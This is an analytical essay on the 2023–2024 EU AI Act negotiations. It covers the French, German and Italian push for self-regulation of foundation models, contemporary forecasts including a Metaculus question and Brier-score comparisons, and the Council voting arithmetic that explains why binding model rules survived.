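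TIME described the extra tier for the most powerful models as voluntary, while Kohn and van Neerven described it as binding but light. Meyer's description of official monitoring for the strongest models supports Kohn and van Neerven. Either way, the text seems to have kept some legal duties for models, since TIME too described the code as an addition. Someone who expected the Commission's text to win was therefore predicting weaker rules for models rather than none.

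Agence Europe was vaguer in its report on the joint paper. It wrote that the chance of a compromise based on a graduated, or tiered, approach seemed "for the time being, to be receding". This was a fair description of the mood after 18 November, but it is compatible with all three claims because Agence Europe didn't say what would replace the compromise. The Commission's text of 19 November also had tiers, which suggests that the graduated approach had weakened but not disappeared.

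Predictions of weaker rules also need a point of comparison, because without one they can hardly be wrong. Parliament's negotiators had moved away from their June 2023 text by October, so rules weaker than that text were close to certain before anyone walked out. Whether the rules would be weaker than the Spanish draft of 5 November was still an open question at the end of that month. TIME called the Commission's text a setback for Parliament, which largely wanted stricter rules for all foundation models, so it seems to have been comparing the text with Parliament's more demanding position.

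### Warnings about what would follow

Many of the bleakest statements from these weeks came from supporters of the model rules, who described what would happen if the negotiators dropped the rules but did not say how likely this was.

The best known is a letter that a group of AI experts sent to the German government on 28 November. In *Give me compromise, or give me chaos*, published the same day, Marcus described it as one of a pair of open letters. The signatories he named included himself, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the former member of Parliament Marietje Schaake, and Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning.

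The signatories argued that only the provider of a foundation model knows its training data, the design of its safeguards and its likely weak points. If the provider does not deal with a severe risk, nobody further down the chain can. They objected to self-regulation because a single unsafe model could endanger the public, even if most companies followed a code. The other letter, published a few days earlier, argued that binding rules could be narrow. They would apply to fewer than 20 companies in the world, each capitalised at more than $100 million, while thousands of European firms would use the models.

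The sentence in the German letter that most resembles a forecast appears in Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023). The experts wrote that if the Act dropped foundation models, people would regard the weakened or failed law as a "historic failure". The sentence describes how bad that outcome would be, not how likely it was.

The Verfassungsblog article itself, which Jascha Bareis published on 5 December, takes the same form. Bareis wrote that the Act already had flaws, but that excluding foundation models "would be the fundamental blow". He thought the negotiators had to include them for the Act to be worthy of its name. He described the lobbying at length but did not predict that it would succeed.

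Several other statements belong in this group:

- CEPS's *EU policymakers* (2023), a commentary of 24 November from a Brussels think tank, urged the negotiators to finish, and warned that the Act might become "its own worst enemy" if it hung around any longer.
- Atomium, a European organisation for science, media and democracy, wrote to Macron, Scholz and the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, on 26 November. It warned that companies that regulate themselves may put profit before public safety.
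- Amnesty International announced in a headline that the three states "risk unravelling" the negotiations.
- Michelangelo Baracchi Bonvicini, Atomium's president, wrote for Euronews on 6 December that failure to agree that week would be one of the EU's biggest lobbying scandals.

Opponents of the model rules issued conditional warnings too. The Innovator's *The EU AI Act’s Endgame* quotes Mistral's Cédric O, who wrote that regulating foundation models could be "the final nail in the coffin for European technological sovereignty". He was warning about what could happen if the rules survived, not predicting that they would, and the other camp's warnings should be read the same way.

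Campaigners on both sides were trying to change the result, so they had a reason to stress the danger. They would have seen little point in appealing to governments whose decisions were certain. The number of warnings is therefore better evidence that people thought the outcome was open than that they expected the rules to fall.

In his article of 28 November, Marcus wrote that the Act was "on the ropes" and that "in the worst case" the EU could end up with nothing after years of work. Quoted alone, these remarks could be mistaken for a prediction that the Act would fail, but he also called the tiered approach the obvious compromise and hoped that some form of it would survive. Bengio had told him by email that even an imperfect criterion for the most powerful models would be far better than no coverage at all.

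Lawyers tended to hedge. On 27 November the law firm Taylor Wessing, where Kohn worked, published an analysis saying that the three governments' U-turn "could jeopardize the entire AI Act". When Kohn and van Neerven updated it two days later, they still warned that the law might fail and still found the outcome difficult to predict, but they added that legislators were optimistic about a deal.

The pessimistic statements also relied partly on the same sources. Much of the news about the breakdown came from one reporter, Luca Bertuzzi of Euractiv. Marcus's first reaction linked to a post by Bertuzzi, Sayeedi cited two of his articles, and the IAPP relied on Euractiv for its account of Spain's mediation. The remark that the joint paper was "a declaration of war" also appeared in several places, so a reader might have taken one angry comment for a consensus. Euractiv attributed it to a Parliament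 official, GZERO Media to a member of Parliament who had spoken to Politico, and Davies to an anonymous official quoted by the campaign group Control AI.

### The reasoning behind the pessimism

The pessimists still had good reasons. The three governments represented nearly half of the EU's population, and GZERO Media wrote that they "need to be appeased". Reiners said they could form a blocking minority. This was slightly wrong, because the Council's rules require at least four states, but several governments had objected to the model rules on 9 November, so a fourth did not seem hard to find.

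The three governments had also committed themselves publicly at a high level. TIME reported that after a joint cabinet meeting in October, Scholz said that France and Germany did not want to affect the development of models in Europe, and Macron warned against regulation that would stifle innovation. Economy ministers from the three countries met in Rome later that month to discuss a common approach to AI. In early November the French finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, told the AI Safety Summit in Britain that "before regulating, we must innovate". It is harder for a president or chancellor to retreat from a public position than for a national expert to withdraw a technical objection.

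There was also no text that both sides could accept. The Spanish draft had lost its support in the Council, and the Commission's replacement was too weak for much of Parliament. A Parliament official told TIME that the Commission had originally proposed the two-tier approach as a compromise between Parliament and the Council. When the three governments rejected it, the Commission softened the proposal within a day. It may have done so to keep the talks alive, which was its job as a broker, but this left Parliament without a firm ally on the issue.

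The idea of starting with voluntary codes instead of binding model rules had some support beyond Paris, Berlin and Rome. The CEPS commentary, whose author admired the Act and thought that Parliament's additions met real needs, argued that the negotiators could have relied on voluntary codes for GPAI systems and left the details to the AI Office, a planned EU body. It suggested "sunrise clauses", which would warn companies that binding rules might follow if problems such as copyright infringement or poor information for smaller firms persisted. This is close to the three governments' plan to consider sanctions later.

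Time was also short, with less than three weeks between the joint paper and the trilogue of 6 December. Besides foundation models, the two sides disagreed about police use of facial recognition and about how to divide enforcement between national authorities and the EU. Tudorache told the IAPP that these disputes were "interlinked" and that negotiators had to solve them in parallel. A failure on models could therefore prevent a deal on everything else.

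These arguments make a strong case that the Act might be late or fail, but a weaker one that it would pass without model rules. A blocking minority can stop a text but cannot make Parliament vote for a different one. The Act would pass without model rules only if Parliament preferred giving them up to losing the whole law. That was plausible, since members of Parliament had also spent more than two years on the Act's bans and high-risk duties. But the three governments had endorsed the rest of the Act too, and they faced the same deadline. The pessimists rarely explained why Parliament would give way first. Sayeedi did consider that the governments might be engaged in "the usual policy posturing and bargaining process", in which case their opening demand was a poor guide to what they would accept.

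## The forecast that binding rules would survive

Most of the optimists and most of the pessimists were talking about the AI Act as a whole. Parliament's negotiators and the Spanish presidency expected a deal but gave no probability that it would contain binding rules for foundation models. Users of the forecasting website Metaculus did forecast the model rules directly, but the figure a news digest quoted dates from the final talks, so it cannot show what they thought in November.

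### Confidence among the negotiators

On 15 November 2023, five days after Parliament's team had walked out, Dragoș Tudorache told the IAPP, "I'm convinced we'll find a way." He had some practical grounds for confidence, because since the October trilogue his side had prepared scenarios for each of the three main disputes so that it would have enough to negotiate with. It had also reserved all of 6 December and, if necessary, the night. He hoped the Council was preparing scenarios too.

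Tudorache was confident about the Act as a whole, though he expected the talks to take longer if the negotiators did not resolve all three disputes on 6 December. He called foundation models the "most difficult" of the three. But Parliament was refusing to accept an Act without duties on models, so anyone who shared his confidence and took that refusal seriously had good reason to expect some model rules. The rules might be light, since he said that Parliament did not want to over-regulate these models either.

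His statement deserves somewhat less weight because he made it three days before France, Germany and Italy set out their common position in the joint paper. A lead negotiator also has an incentive to sound confident, because talk of failure can encourage the other side to hold out. But he knew much more about the talks than most of the people predicting trouble.

Brando Benifei, Parliament's other lead negotiator, spoke of an "urge" to reach agreement. The United States had recently issued an executive order on AI, the G7 had released a code of conduct and Britain had held its safety summit. He wanted the EU to "put our chip on the table" as well. The urgency was a reason to expect an Act, but a weak reason to expect binding rules for models, since France, Germany and Italy wanted to build on the G7's work and could have presented a code of conduct as Europe's contribution.

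Shortly before the trilogue in early December, Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council confident of reaching an agreement* reported that the Spanish presidency was confident too, but that some member states doubted the talks could finish on 6 December. Spain had firmer grounds for confidence than Tudorache did three weeks earlier, because the governments had approved a revised negotiating mandate on 1 December.

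The parties' positions gave outsiders another reason for optimism. Stanford CRFM (2023), Stanford University's research centre on foundation models, set them out on 1 December. Parliament wanted requirements, and the Commission and the Spanish presidency favoured a two-tier approach. The Council was divided, with France, Germany and Italy advocating self-regulation. On this account the three governments were fairly isolated, although the centre also called the way forward "murky".

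On 27 November, Spain refused to go beyond codes of conduct, but it may still have preferred a two-tier approach and been waiting for the governments to give it new instructions.

### Whether the three governments were bargaining

Sayeedi suggested that the French and German move might be ordinary posturing, which Sayeedi called "part and parcel" of the run-up to any EU negotiation. If so, the governments were asking for more than they expected to get, which is a different reason to expect the binding rules to survive.

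A forecaster who believed that the governments were bargaining should have expected weaker rules rather than none, because most of the possible compromises between Parliament's adopted text and the three governments' codes include at least some legal duties. The Spanish draft of 5 November was one such compromise, and the Commission's text of 19 November was probably another.

The joint paper supported the rest of the Act and was open to later sanctions, which fits the view that the governments were only posturing. But governments that are only posturing usually leave themselves an easier way to back down. These governments had rejected a two-tier approach, the obvious compromise, and Scholz and Macron had committed themselves in public.

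Even if all the demands were tactical, a deal was not certain. Negotiations can fail when each side thinks the other is bluffing and waits too long for it to give way, and the negotiators had little time left. Sayeedi said only that the demands might be tactical, but he was more definite that an exemption for general-purpose models would leave the Act barely more effective than President Biden's executive orders on AI.

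### The report that the talks would speed up

Rinke reported for Reuters, in *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation*, that the agreement between the three governments "is expected to accelerate negotiations at the European level", but did not name anyone who expected this. ETCentric was more cautious and wrote in *Germany, France and Italy Strike AI Deal, Pushing EU Forward* (21 November 2023) that the agreement could "potentially" speed up the talks.

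The reasoning is probably that the Council could not negotiate well while its largest members objected without agreeing on an alternative. Once they had a common position, Spain would at least know what it had to accommodate. This is sensible, but it considers only one of the two institutions that had to agree. If the Council had quickly united behind the joint paper, it would have entered the trilogue with a position that Parliament rejected.

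The Reuters report is therefore optimistic about timing but offers little support for binding rules. If the paper had worked as intended, faster talks would have produced an Act with codes of conduct for models. Nine days later, there was still no sign of faster talks. The technical meeting of 27 November ended without progress on foundation models, according to Agence Europe, though both sides kept 6 December as their target. They reached a deal on 8 December, but it contained the kind of rules that the three governments had opposed, so it does not show that their paper helped.

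### The Metaculus question

The clearest forecast of model rules came from Metaculus, a site that combines users' probabilities for future events into a community forecast. Three users, RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023), opened the question *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* on 10 October 2023, a month before the talks broke down. It was due to close on 31 December 2025, and 92 people made forecasts. It resolved Yes on 12 July 2024, the day the Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal.

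The question belonged to Metaculus's Future of AI series. According to *Metaculus Launches Future of AI Series*, the series started from a list of key questions by Arb Research, and Metaculus analyst Will Aldred developed some of them for the site. The question predates the November dispute, so it was not designed to measure who would win.

The community's last forecast was 99%, but this is almost worthless as evidence of foresight. Parliament had approved the final text in March 2024 and the Council in May, so anyone who checked the news before July would have given a similar answer. Metaculus also records a "spot" score, based on the forecasts at a single moment, but for this question that moment was 13 October 2023, before the October trilogue and four weeks before the walkout.

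No community forecasts are available for 10 November to 5 December 2023, when the rules seemed to be in the greatest danger. The total of 92 forecasters covers the whole time the question was open, so it does not show how many people had taken part by November or whether they lowered their forecasts after the joint paper.

The resolution criteria, which set out what would count as Yes, are not available either. This leaves two uncertainties about what the forecasters were predicting.

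The forecast depended partly on how much regulation would count as binding rules surviving. Under a lenient standard, the Commission's text of 19 November would probably have counted, even though it mentioned no sanctions. A compulsory model card written into the Act at the three governments' request might have counted too. A forecaster could then have expected the governments to win most of what they wanted and still have given a 90% chance that binding rules would survive. Under a stricter standard that required enforceable safety duties, the same forecaster should have given a much lower probability.

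The exact resolution criteria probably did not affect how the question resolved, because the outcome was clear. Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024) found many elements of the centre's own proposal in the final Act, though the Act gave outside researchers no right of access to models. The criteria still matter for interpreting the earlier probabilities, because forecasters had to estimate them without knowing which text would be adopted.

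The other uncertainty is how Metaculus would have handled the question if the Act had failed. It might have resolved the question No, or annulled it because there was no Act to contain any rules. In the first case, the forecast is the probability that model rules become law, and in the second it is the probability that the Act contains them if it passes, which can be much higher.

### The 95% in a news digest

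One earlier figure from the question survives in Improve the News' *EU Agrees on Landmark AI Regulation Deal*, a short digest of news and opinion, which put the community's forecast at 95%. Quoted without a date, the figure could seem to show that forecasters were nearly certain the rules would survive while journalists expected them to fall.

The date of the 95% figure undermines this interpretation. The digest reports the provisional deal that officials announced on Friday 8 December, but its web address, which seems to come from an earlier version, refers to stalled talks that would resume on Friday. The figure therefore dates from about 7 to 9 December, when negotiators may already have provisionally settled the model rules, or even finished the whole Act. It does not show what Metaculus users believed in November, so comparing it with that month's pessimistic statements would be a mistake.

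In early December, after the deal, it was still reasonable to allow a 5% chance that the rules would fail. The International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* reports that the agreement on foundation models left some countries dissatisfied, and that some of them discussed going back to the trilogue. Four member states could have been enough to block the text. The countries that had discussed reopening it decided against doing so, and Coreper approved the deal.

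### Even odds and high confidence

Suppose that the Metaculus forecast had been high in November as well. It could still have been compatible with Zenner's even odds on passage before the elections. If the question covered the failure of the Act, the probability has two parts:

P(model rules become law) = P(the Act passes) × P(model rules, given that the Act passes)

The chance that binding model rules would become law before the elections could not be higher than the chance that the Act would pass by then, or the chance that it would contain the rules if it passed. Someone who gave the Act a 50% chance of passing in time could give the rules at most a 50% chance, however sure they were that Parliament would insist on them.

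But the Metaculus question was open until the end of 2025, about a year and a half after the elections, so an Act that missed the elections could still pass in time. Zenner thought a law that missed the February window would slip to early 2025. The chance of passage by the end of 2025 is therefore 50%, plus the other 50% multiplied by the chance that a delayed Act would still pass by then.

The table works this out for invented but plausible values. Each row starts from even odds on passage before the elections.

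| Chance that a delayed Act passes by the end of 2025 | Chance that the Act passes at all by then | Model rules become law, if 70% likely given passage | Model rules become law, if 95% likely given passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 56% | 76% |
| 90% | 95% | 66.5% | about 90% |

A person in the bottom right corner can consistently give 50% to one event and about 90% to the other. They think the Act could easily be late, but that it would almost certainly pass eventually and that Parliament would not sign it without model rules. A person in the top left corner is just as unsure about the elections, but also worries that a delayed Act would lose support and that Parliament might give in.

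A forecast as high as 95% would have required stronger assumptions. Starting from Zenner's 50%, it requires a delayed Act to have at least a 90% chance of passing, and 90% is enough only if any Act that passes is certain to include model rules. In November that would have been a bold but coherent view. If Metaculus would have annulled the question in the absence of an Act, the forecasters could have ignored the risk of failure, and a 95% forecast would have reflected only their expectation that Parliament would hold out.

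Metaculus users also forecast the date of passage in a separate question, *When will the EU pass the AI Act?* (PhilippSchoenegger, 2021). It attracted 55 forecasters and resolved to 21 May 2024, when the Council gave its final approval. The community's last estimate was 30 May, nine days late. Dividing the chance of model rules by the chance of passage by the end of 2025 would show how likely forecasters thought it was that an Act, if passed, would keep the rules. This would require November forecasts for both questions, neither of which is available, and the question on model rules would have to resolve No if the Act failed.

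### What a Brier score can compare

The Brier score is a common way of grading a probability after the result is known. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. For an event that happened:

- a forecast of 95% scores (1 − 0.95)², or 0.0025;
- a forecast of 50% scores (1 − 0.5)², or 0.25;
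- a forecast of 10% scores (1 − 0.1)², or 0.81.

If the event had not happened, the 95% forecast would have scored 0.9025, the 10% forecast 0.01, and the 50% forecast still 0.25. Squaring makes confident mistakes score much worse, which gives people a reason to state what they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely can expect an average score of 0.21 by saying so, but about 0.27 by claiming to be 95% sure.

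Applying these numbers directly to the AI Act may be misleading. The Act passed before the elections and contained model rules, so the 95% in the digest scores 0.0025, Zenner's even odds score 0.25 and the upper end of his earlier range scores 0.81. Lower scores are better, so the Metaculus community seems to have done a hundred times better than Zenner did with his even odds, although he was close to the talks.

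Ranking these forecasts by score would be meaningless, because they concerned different events. Zenner had to allow for a late Act, whereas the Metaculus users had until the end of 2025. Some events are also harder to predict than others. The best possible forecast for a fair coin is 50%, which scores 0.25 every time, while someone who gives 95% to a near certainty gets a far better score without showing any more skill. The timing also differed, since Zenner spoke in the middle of the breakdown and the digest appeared around the time of the deal.

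An earlier forecast about the same law shows how little one can learn from a single score. In Metaculus' *Will the EU Parliament endorse a negotiating mandate for the AI Act* (2023), 33 forecasters together gave a 62% chance that Parliament would adopt its position before 16 June 2023. Parliament did so two days before that date, by a very wide margin. The forecast's Brier score of about 0.14 is better than Zenner's 0.25, but the question had opened only eleven days before the vote, and the margin suggests that a higher forecast would have been justified.

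A fair comparison needs forecasts of the same event made at about the same time, and preferably many such events, since a single outcome may reflect luck. Metaculus's peer score partly addresses this by comparing forecasters with others on the same question. For November 2023, a fair test would compare Zenner's 50% with other people's mid-November forecasts of whether the act would pass before the elections. It would also compare the community's November forecasts of model rules with those of people who expected the three governments to win.

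## Why three large governments did not get their way

The size of France, Germany and Italy could give them a veto in the Council at best. Anyone who expected them to win in November 2023 had to assume that they could also impose their view, which seemed plausible because of their size.

### The vote arithmetic

The official population figures that the Council used for 2023, in the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2022/2518* (2022), give Germany 18.59% of the EU's population, France 15.16% and Italy 13.32%. Together they had 47.07%, well over the 35% that a blocking minority has to exceed. That left the other 24 states with 52.93%, less than the 65% that a text normally needs.

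This was still not enough for a veto, because at least four states have to withhold support. The Council of the EU explains that the population test does not apply when only three states are against.

The fourth state could be tiny, as long as France, Germany and Italy stayed together. The table shows the result for several possible coalitions. It includes Poland, Austria and Slovakia because each raised some concern about the Act between December 2023 and February 2024.

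| Governments withholding support | Share of EU population | Can they block? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy | 47.07% | No, only three states |
| Germany, France, Italy, Malta | 47.19% | Yes |
| France, Italy, Poland, Austria | 38.89% | Yes |
| France, Italy, Austria, Slovakia | 31.69% | No, too few people |
| France, Poland, Austria, Slovakia | 26.78% | No, too few people |

Passing their own version would have been much harder. The three governments needed twelve more states, with another 17.93% of the population, and then a majority in Parliament.

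It is less clear whether they had the fourth state they needed for a veto. Several governments had objected to the Spanish draft on 9 November, but objecting in a working party was far less consequential than rejecting the whole Act would have been.

Poland was the largest candidate to join France, Germany and Italy. At a debriefing on 15 December, a week after the political deal, it joined them in insisting that they would not sign off before a final text was ready, according to Axios' *EU isn't done with its AI Act yet* (2023). The four states had 55.48% of the EU's population. But asking to see the text first is normal, and is weak evidence of what Poland thought of the model rules.

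Austria was a better match on the subject. In January 2024 the law firm Pinsent Masons cited a Politico report that Austria and Italy also leaned towards less stringent rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. However, when Austria approved the Act in February, it attached a statement about other matters, which Bertuzzi (2024) lists in Euractiv as data protection, consumer law, remote biometric identification and the exceptions for police. Austria therefore seems to have worried at least as much about too little protection as about too much regulation.

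Governments that dislike a law for opposite reasons can still block it together in the Council, but they would find it much harder to agree on what to ask for in return for their votes. The three governments could probably have found a fourth that was unhappy with the Act, but there is no good evidence that four governments were ever ready to reject it over the model rules at the same time.

### From the Commission's compromise to the deadlock of 27 November

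The Commission's compromise text of 19 November kept two tiers but dropped the words "foundation model". It distinguished instead between general-purpose AI models and the systems based on them, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2023). The three governments had made nearly the same distinction in their joint paper, but they wanted rules only for the systems.

The Commission also borrowed model cards and codes from the three governments' proposal, and DLA Piper reads the codes as a response to their joint paper. The governments could therefore recognise parts of their proposal in the text, but the Commission had attached those parts to legal duties.

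Parliament answered in a working document of 24 November that its negotiators could generally accept codes of practice on two conditions. The codes had to complement the transparency rules for all foundation models, and smaller firms, civil society and academics had to draft them. The second condition would have prevented the largest providers from writing their own rules.

Agence Europe's *AI Act, EU Member States to meet on 23 November* reported that the Council's telecommunications working party was due to meet that day to look for a common approach. Whether or not the governments found one, Spain refused to go beyond codes of conduct at the technical meeting on 27 November, which ended in deadlock.

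Parliament did bring some flexibility to that meeting. According to Agence Europe, its negotiators suggested that:

- the criteria for telling models apart could change as the technology evolved;
- models used in fundamental research could fall outside the rules;
- the future AI Office could examine a model's technical documentation and evaluate the model.

All of these offers concerned how binding rules would work, so Parliament had not conceded anything on whether the rules should be binding, which mattered most to the three governments.

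### The presidency's note and the ambassadors' answer

Spain's refusal on 27 November looks odd because, in a note to the Coreper ambassadors dated the next day, the Spanish presidency asked the governments to accept binding duties in two tiers. The note, published as the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), included full draft articles, with definitions, a procedure for classifying models and separate lists of duties.

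Writing all that would have taken more than a night, so Spain was almost certainly preparing to ask for binding duties while it was refusing them in the talks. This supports the idea that it was waiting for new instructions. Spain may also, or instead, have used "codes" loosely, since its own draft relied heavily on codes of practice.

Under the Spanish draft, a provider could show that it met its duties by following a code that the Commission had approved. A provider that did not follow one would keep those duties and have to show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. Under the three governments' plan, a provider that ignored a code would at first have faced no penalty and possibly no duty.

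In the note, the presidency presented the proposal as modest, with "only very limited obligations" for GPAI models. It also argued that one text could merge the Council's rules for GPAI systems with Parliament's rules for foundation models, because the two seemed to share "the same concerns and objectives".

Other parts of the note gave the governments reasons to agree. National authorities would keep supervising AI systems, and a new AI Office inside the Commission would supervise only the models. The AI Board, in which the member states coordinate, would get more tasks. The presidency also said it would insist on implementing acts for later changes to the rules, because these give governments more influence than the delegated acts that Parliament preferred. But it warned that it would have to give way in some of the six places where the Council and Parliament disagreed on which to use.

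The presidency's choice of questions also mattered. In its note, it asked whether governments could accept the draft, and whether they could also accept adding measurements of energy use to the codes and exempting some open-source models. It did not offer a version with codes alone, so a government that wanted one had to reject the presidency's text five days before the trilogue, when eleven other topics still needed agreement.

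The ambassadors approved a revised mandate on Friday 1 December, Agence Europe's *Member States approve Presidency of EU Council's revised negotiating mandate* reported. The discussion was intense, according to Table.Media's *AI Act dispute over foundation models and GPAI before the trilogue*. France opposed tough regulation and wanted "regulated self-regulation", while other countries were somewhat more flexible. Spain was confident it could bring France, Germany and Italy back under the Council's mandate, which suggests they did not fully support it that afternoon.

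It remains unclear how much of the draft on foundation models the ambassadors endorsed. France could let the talks go ahead and still oppose the outcome later, so it had less need to fight on 1 December.

The mandate left Spain considerable room to negotiate. Carme Artigas, the Spanish state secretary who led the talks for the Council, told ministers on 5 December that it was "sufficiently concrete but also broad", as quoted in Table.Media's *Trilogue on the AI Act* (2023). She also said the governments had aligned their positions. Eunews' *Spanish presidency wants to close the European AI Act trilogues today* (2023), however, still described the three governments' resistance on foundation models as the real hurdle.

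### The talks of 6 to 8 December

The trilogue began at 3 p.m. on Wednesday and went on through the night. Expectations were so high that the Council's website briefly announced an agreement before there was one (IAPP, 2023). By early Thursday the negotiators had provisional terms for general-purpose AI. According to a document seen by Reuters, the Commission would keep a list of models with systemic risk, and providers would publish detailed summaries of their training content.

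The negotiators therefore settled the dispute over foundation models, which had nearly ended the talks in November, in the first session. They kept negotiating over police use of AI until one o'clock on Thursday afternoon, when the session ended after 22 hours. One person present told Reuters that the negotiators were exhausted and needed sleep before looking at the texts again.

Negotiators resumed talks on Friday morning and finished shortly before midnight on 8 December, after more than 37 hours in total. Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach to models "seems to have prevailed". The codes that France, Germany and Italy had asked for would still exist, but to help providers comply with the law. Agence Europe thought the Council fared better than Parliament on the subjects discussed on Friday. Parliament gave up its demand for a complete ban on live facial recognition, and the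 deal left military and defence uses outside the Act, even when a contractor carried them out.

The outcome looks like a trade of model rules for security exemptions, but the order of the negotiations fits separate bargains about as well. Dragoș Tudorache had said in November that the main disputes were interlinked, and France lost the most on models but gained on security, where it had led the request for the military exemption. However, the negotiators reached provisional terms on models more than a day before they settled policing. If they made a trade, Parliament received its half first and had to hope that the Council would still make concessions on Friday.

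Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible for the Act, celebrated "a binding but balanced framework for large AI models". His official comment on the deal, *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (2023), listed "let developers self-regulate" among the arguments that companies, backed by countries outside the EU, had used to discourage the Commission. He did not mention that three EU governments had proposed something similar three weeks earlier.

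### The attempt to reopen the deal

France's digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, called the December deal a "step" and said that France would keep negotiating for innovators and for national security, Axios reported. Some of the text was still negotiable, because a political agreement on a long law leaves weeks of technical drafting.

But little of the text still open to change could affect anyone's duties. Bertuzzi reports that governments tried informally to influence the preamble, since the negotiators had already settled the operative articles. A preamble can guide how regulators and courts interpret a duty, but it cannot easily remove one.

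Belgium took over the presidency in January and presented the final version on 24 January. Most governments kept their reservations at first because they had not had enough time to study it. Mangin's *EU Member States voice their concerns and questions* reported that a group of countries led by France was still trying to change parts of the text. Paris and Berlin reportedly wanted to revisit the rules on general-purpose AI. Some governments also wanted a smaller mandate for the AI Office, which would have weakened enforcement without changing the duties.

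According to Bertuzzi, France sought enough allies to win concessions or even reject the agreement, and it also tried to delay the ambassadors' vote. On 31 January, a coalition of campaign groups said in EDRi's *Council to vote on EU AI Act* (2024) that France and Germany had tried to form a blocking minority. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, had fought both governments over police surveillance, so its view of their motives is hardly neutral, but its account of the attempt agrees with Bertuzzi's reporting.

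Belgium asked the governments to accept or reject the text, and refused significant changes that might endanger the agreement with Parliament. It also kept the vote on 2 February. The short timetable left time for the lawyers' final checks and limited last-minute lobbying.

Germany was the first of the three to announce that it would support the Act. Volker Wissing, the digital minister, did so on 30 January, and his party, the liberal FDP, dropped its objections. According to Mangin's *Artificial intelligence*, Wissing spoke of "an acceptable compromise" and said that he had obtained improvements for small and medium-sized firms. Bertuzzi reported instead that Wissing was isolated among his coalition partners and had to give in. Since Belgium was resisting changes to the text, the compromise was probably more between German ministers than between Germany and the rest of the EU.

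Germany's decision mattered so much because of its population. France and Italy together had 28.36% of the EU's population, according to the 2024 figures that the Council of the EU (2023) had published in December. Without Germany, they needed at least two more states with more than 6.64% between them to block the Act. Poland and one small state would have been enough, but it would have been hard to recruit several small states instead in three days.

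Italy then decided not to oppose the Act either. According to Bertuzzi, it had no leading AI start-up to defend, and it wanted to avoid a public quarrel while it held the presidency of the G7, where AI was an important topic. That left France, with 15.11% of the EU's population, needing at least three other governments representing almost another 20% to block the Act.

All 27 ambassadors approved the text on 2 February. France approved it "with strict conditions" about how the EU would apply the law. It wanted the Commission to protect trade secrets, avoid hampering competitive European models and reconsider the threshold for systemic risk. In Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*, the French economy ministry said its position had become favourable "because we have been heard".

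This overstated what the ministry achieved. France may have obtained firmer assurances, but it did not change the rules. Agence Europe reports two gains, a regular update of the threshold and a reference to business secrecy in the preamble. But the Spanish draft of 28 November had already let the Commission update the thresholds as technology changed, and protected trade secrets in the information that providers give to other companies. A source told Agence Europe that the definition of models with systemic risk had not changed.

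The unanimous vote is also weak evidence that everyone was satisfied. Once France could no longer block the Act, voting against it would have achieved nothing. The French government still hoped to influence how the Act was applied, and offered to host all or part of the AI Office. Slovakia approved the Act but asked for clearer definitions of critical terms, and Austria approved it with its statement about police exceptions.

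### What best explains the outcome

Parliament entered the December talks with a firm position on both model rules and live facial recognition. The same negotiators settled both issues within three days, under the same deadline, yet Parliament largely won on models and largely lost on facial recognition. Its determination and the lack of time cannot by themselves explain that difference.

The clearest difference was in the Council. Many governments wanted exceptions for the police, and France was among the most insistent. On models, France, Germany and Italy faced a presidency that preferred two tiers and other governments that were at least willing to discuss them. Parliament may also have been less united on policing than on models, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the three governments lost mainly because they could not win over the rest of the Council.

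Parliament's red line still mattered a great deal. Bertuzzi reports that its members were united in finding it unacceptable to exempt the most powerful models while smaller companies carried the burden. They held to this in the working document of 24 November and again at the meeting three days later, when they could have accepted codes alone and saved the Act. Their refusal explains why the Act could not pass without model rules, but not why it passed at all, since a refusal by one side can just as easily end in failure, as it nearly did on 10 November.

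The deadline helps explain why the three governments did not get their way. The IAPP expected a failed negotiation to delay the law by at least a year. Charlie Hawes of the law firm Bristows pointed out that talks would then restart under a Hungarian presidency, with new commissioners and perhaps a very different Parliament. DLA Piper also thought the pressure to finish might push the more reluctant lawmakers towards a compromise.

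However, both sides were under deadline pressure, and delay might have suited the opponents of model rules. EDRi feared that a new Commission and Parliament would split up the Act and adopt weaker rules on general-purpose AI, or none. France's attempt to postpone the February vote suggests that it did not fear delay very much. Time pressure hurt France because most other governments wanted the law soon and would have blamed whoever stopped it.

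Divisions inside the governments mattered most in January. Besides Wissing's isolation in Berlin, Bertuzzi describes a split in Paris. The economy ministry was critical of the Act, but the culture ministry wanted to protect copyright owners, and the interior ministry was satisfied with the exceptions for police. A French vote against the Act would have put at risk what the culture and interior ministries each wanted. The Council's gains on security may have helped the model rules in this way, even if nobody traded one for the other in December.

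Much of this account comes from a single reporter citing unnamed sources. Wissing's public change of position and the ambassadors' discussion on 1 December, when France seemed more isolated than the others, are consistent with it. There is little direct evidence of what German and Italian ministers were saying to each other before the December deal.

Negotiators were already discussing two tiers in October, before the joint paper existed. The Act's tiered framework is therefore unlikely to have come from disputes between France and Germany over GPAI and biometric safeguards, as Haziyev argues in a master's thesis comparing the two countries' positions. Their differences may, however, have made it easier to return to the tiers.

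The presidency's control of the text is the best-documented explanation. Spain wrote the question that the ambassadors answered in December and left out the option of codes alone, and Belgium refused to reopen the articles in January. But this control helped Spain only after it had made the text easier for its opponents to accept. The governments had turned against Spain's draft of 5 November within days. The new draft offered them codes of practice and described the duties it imposed as very limited.

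There is least evidence that public campaigning changed the result. Most of the appeals to the three governments came in the last week of November. By then Spain had probably written most of its note, and Parliament's position was firm. The appeals could still have influenced some ambassadors on 1 December, or made it more embarrassing to block the Act. But when Wissing and the French economy ministry explained why they now supported the Act, both cited concessions.

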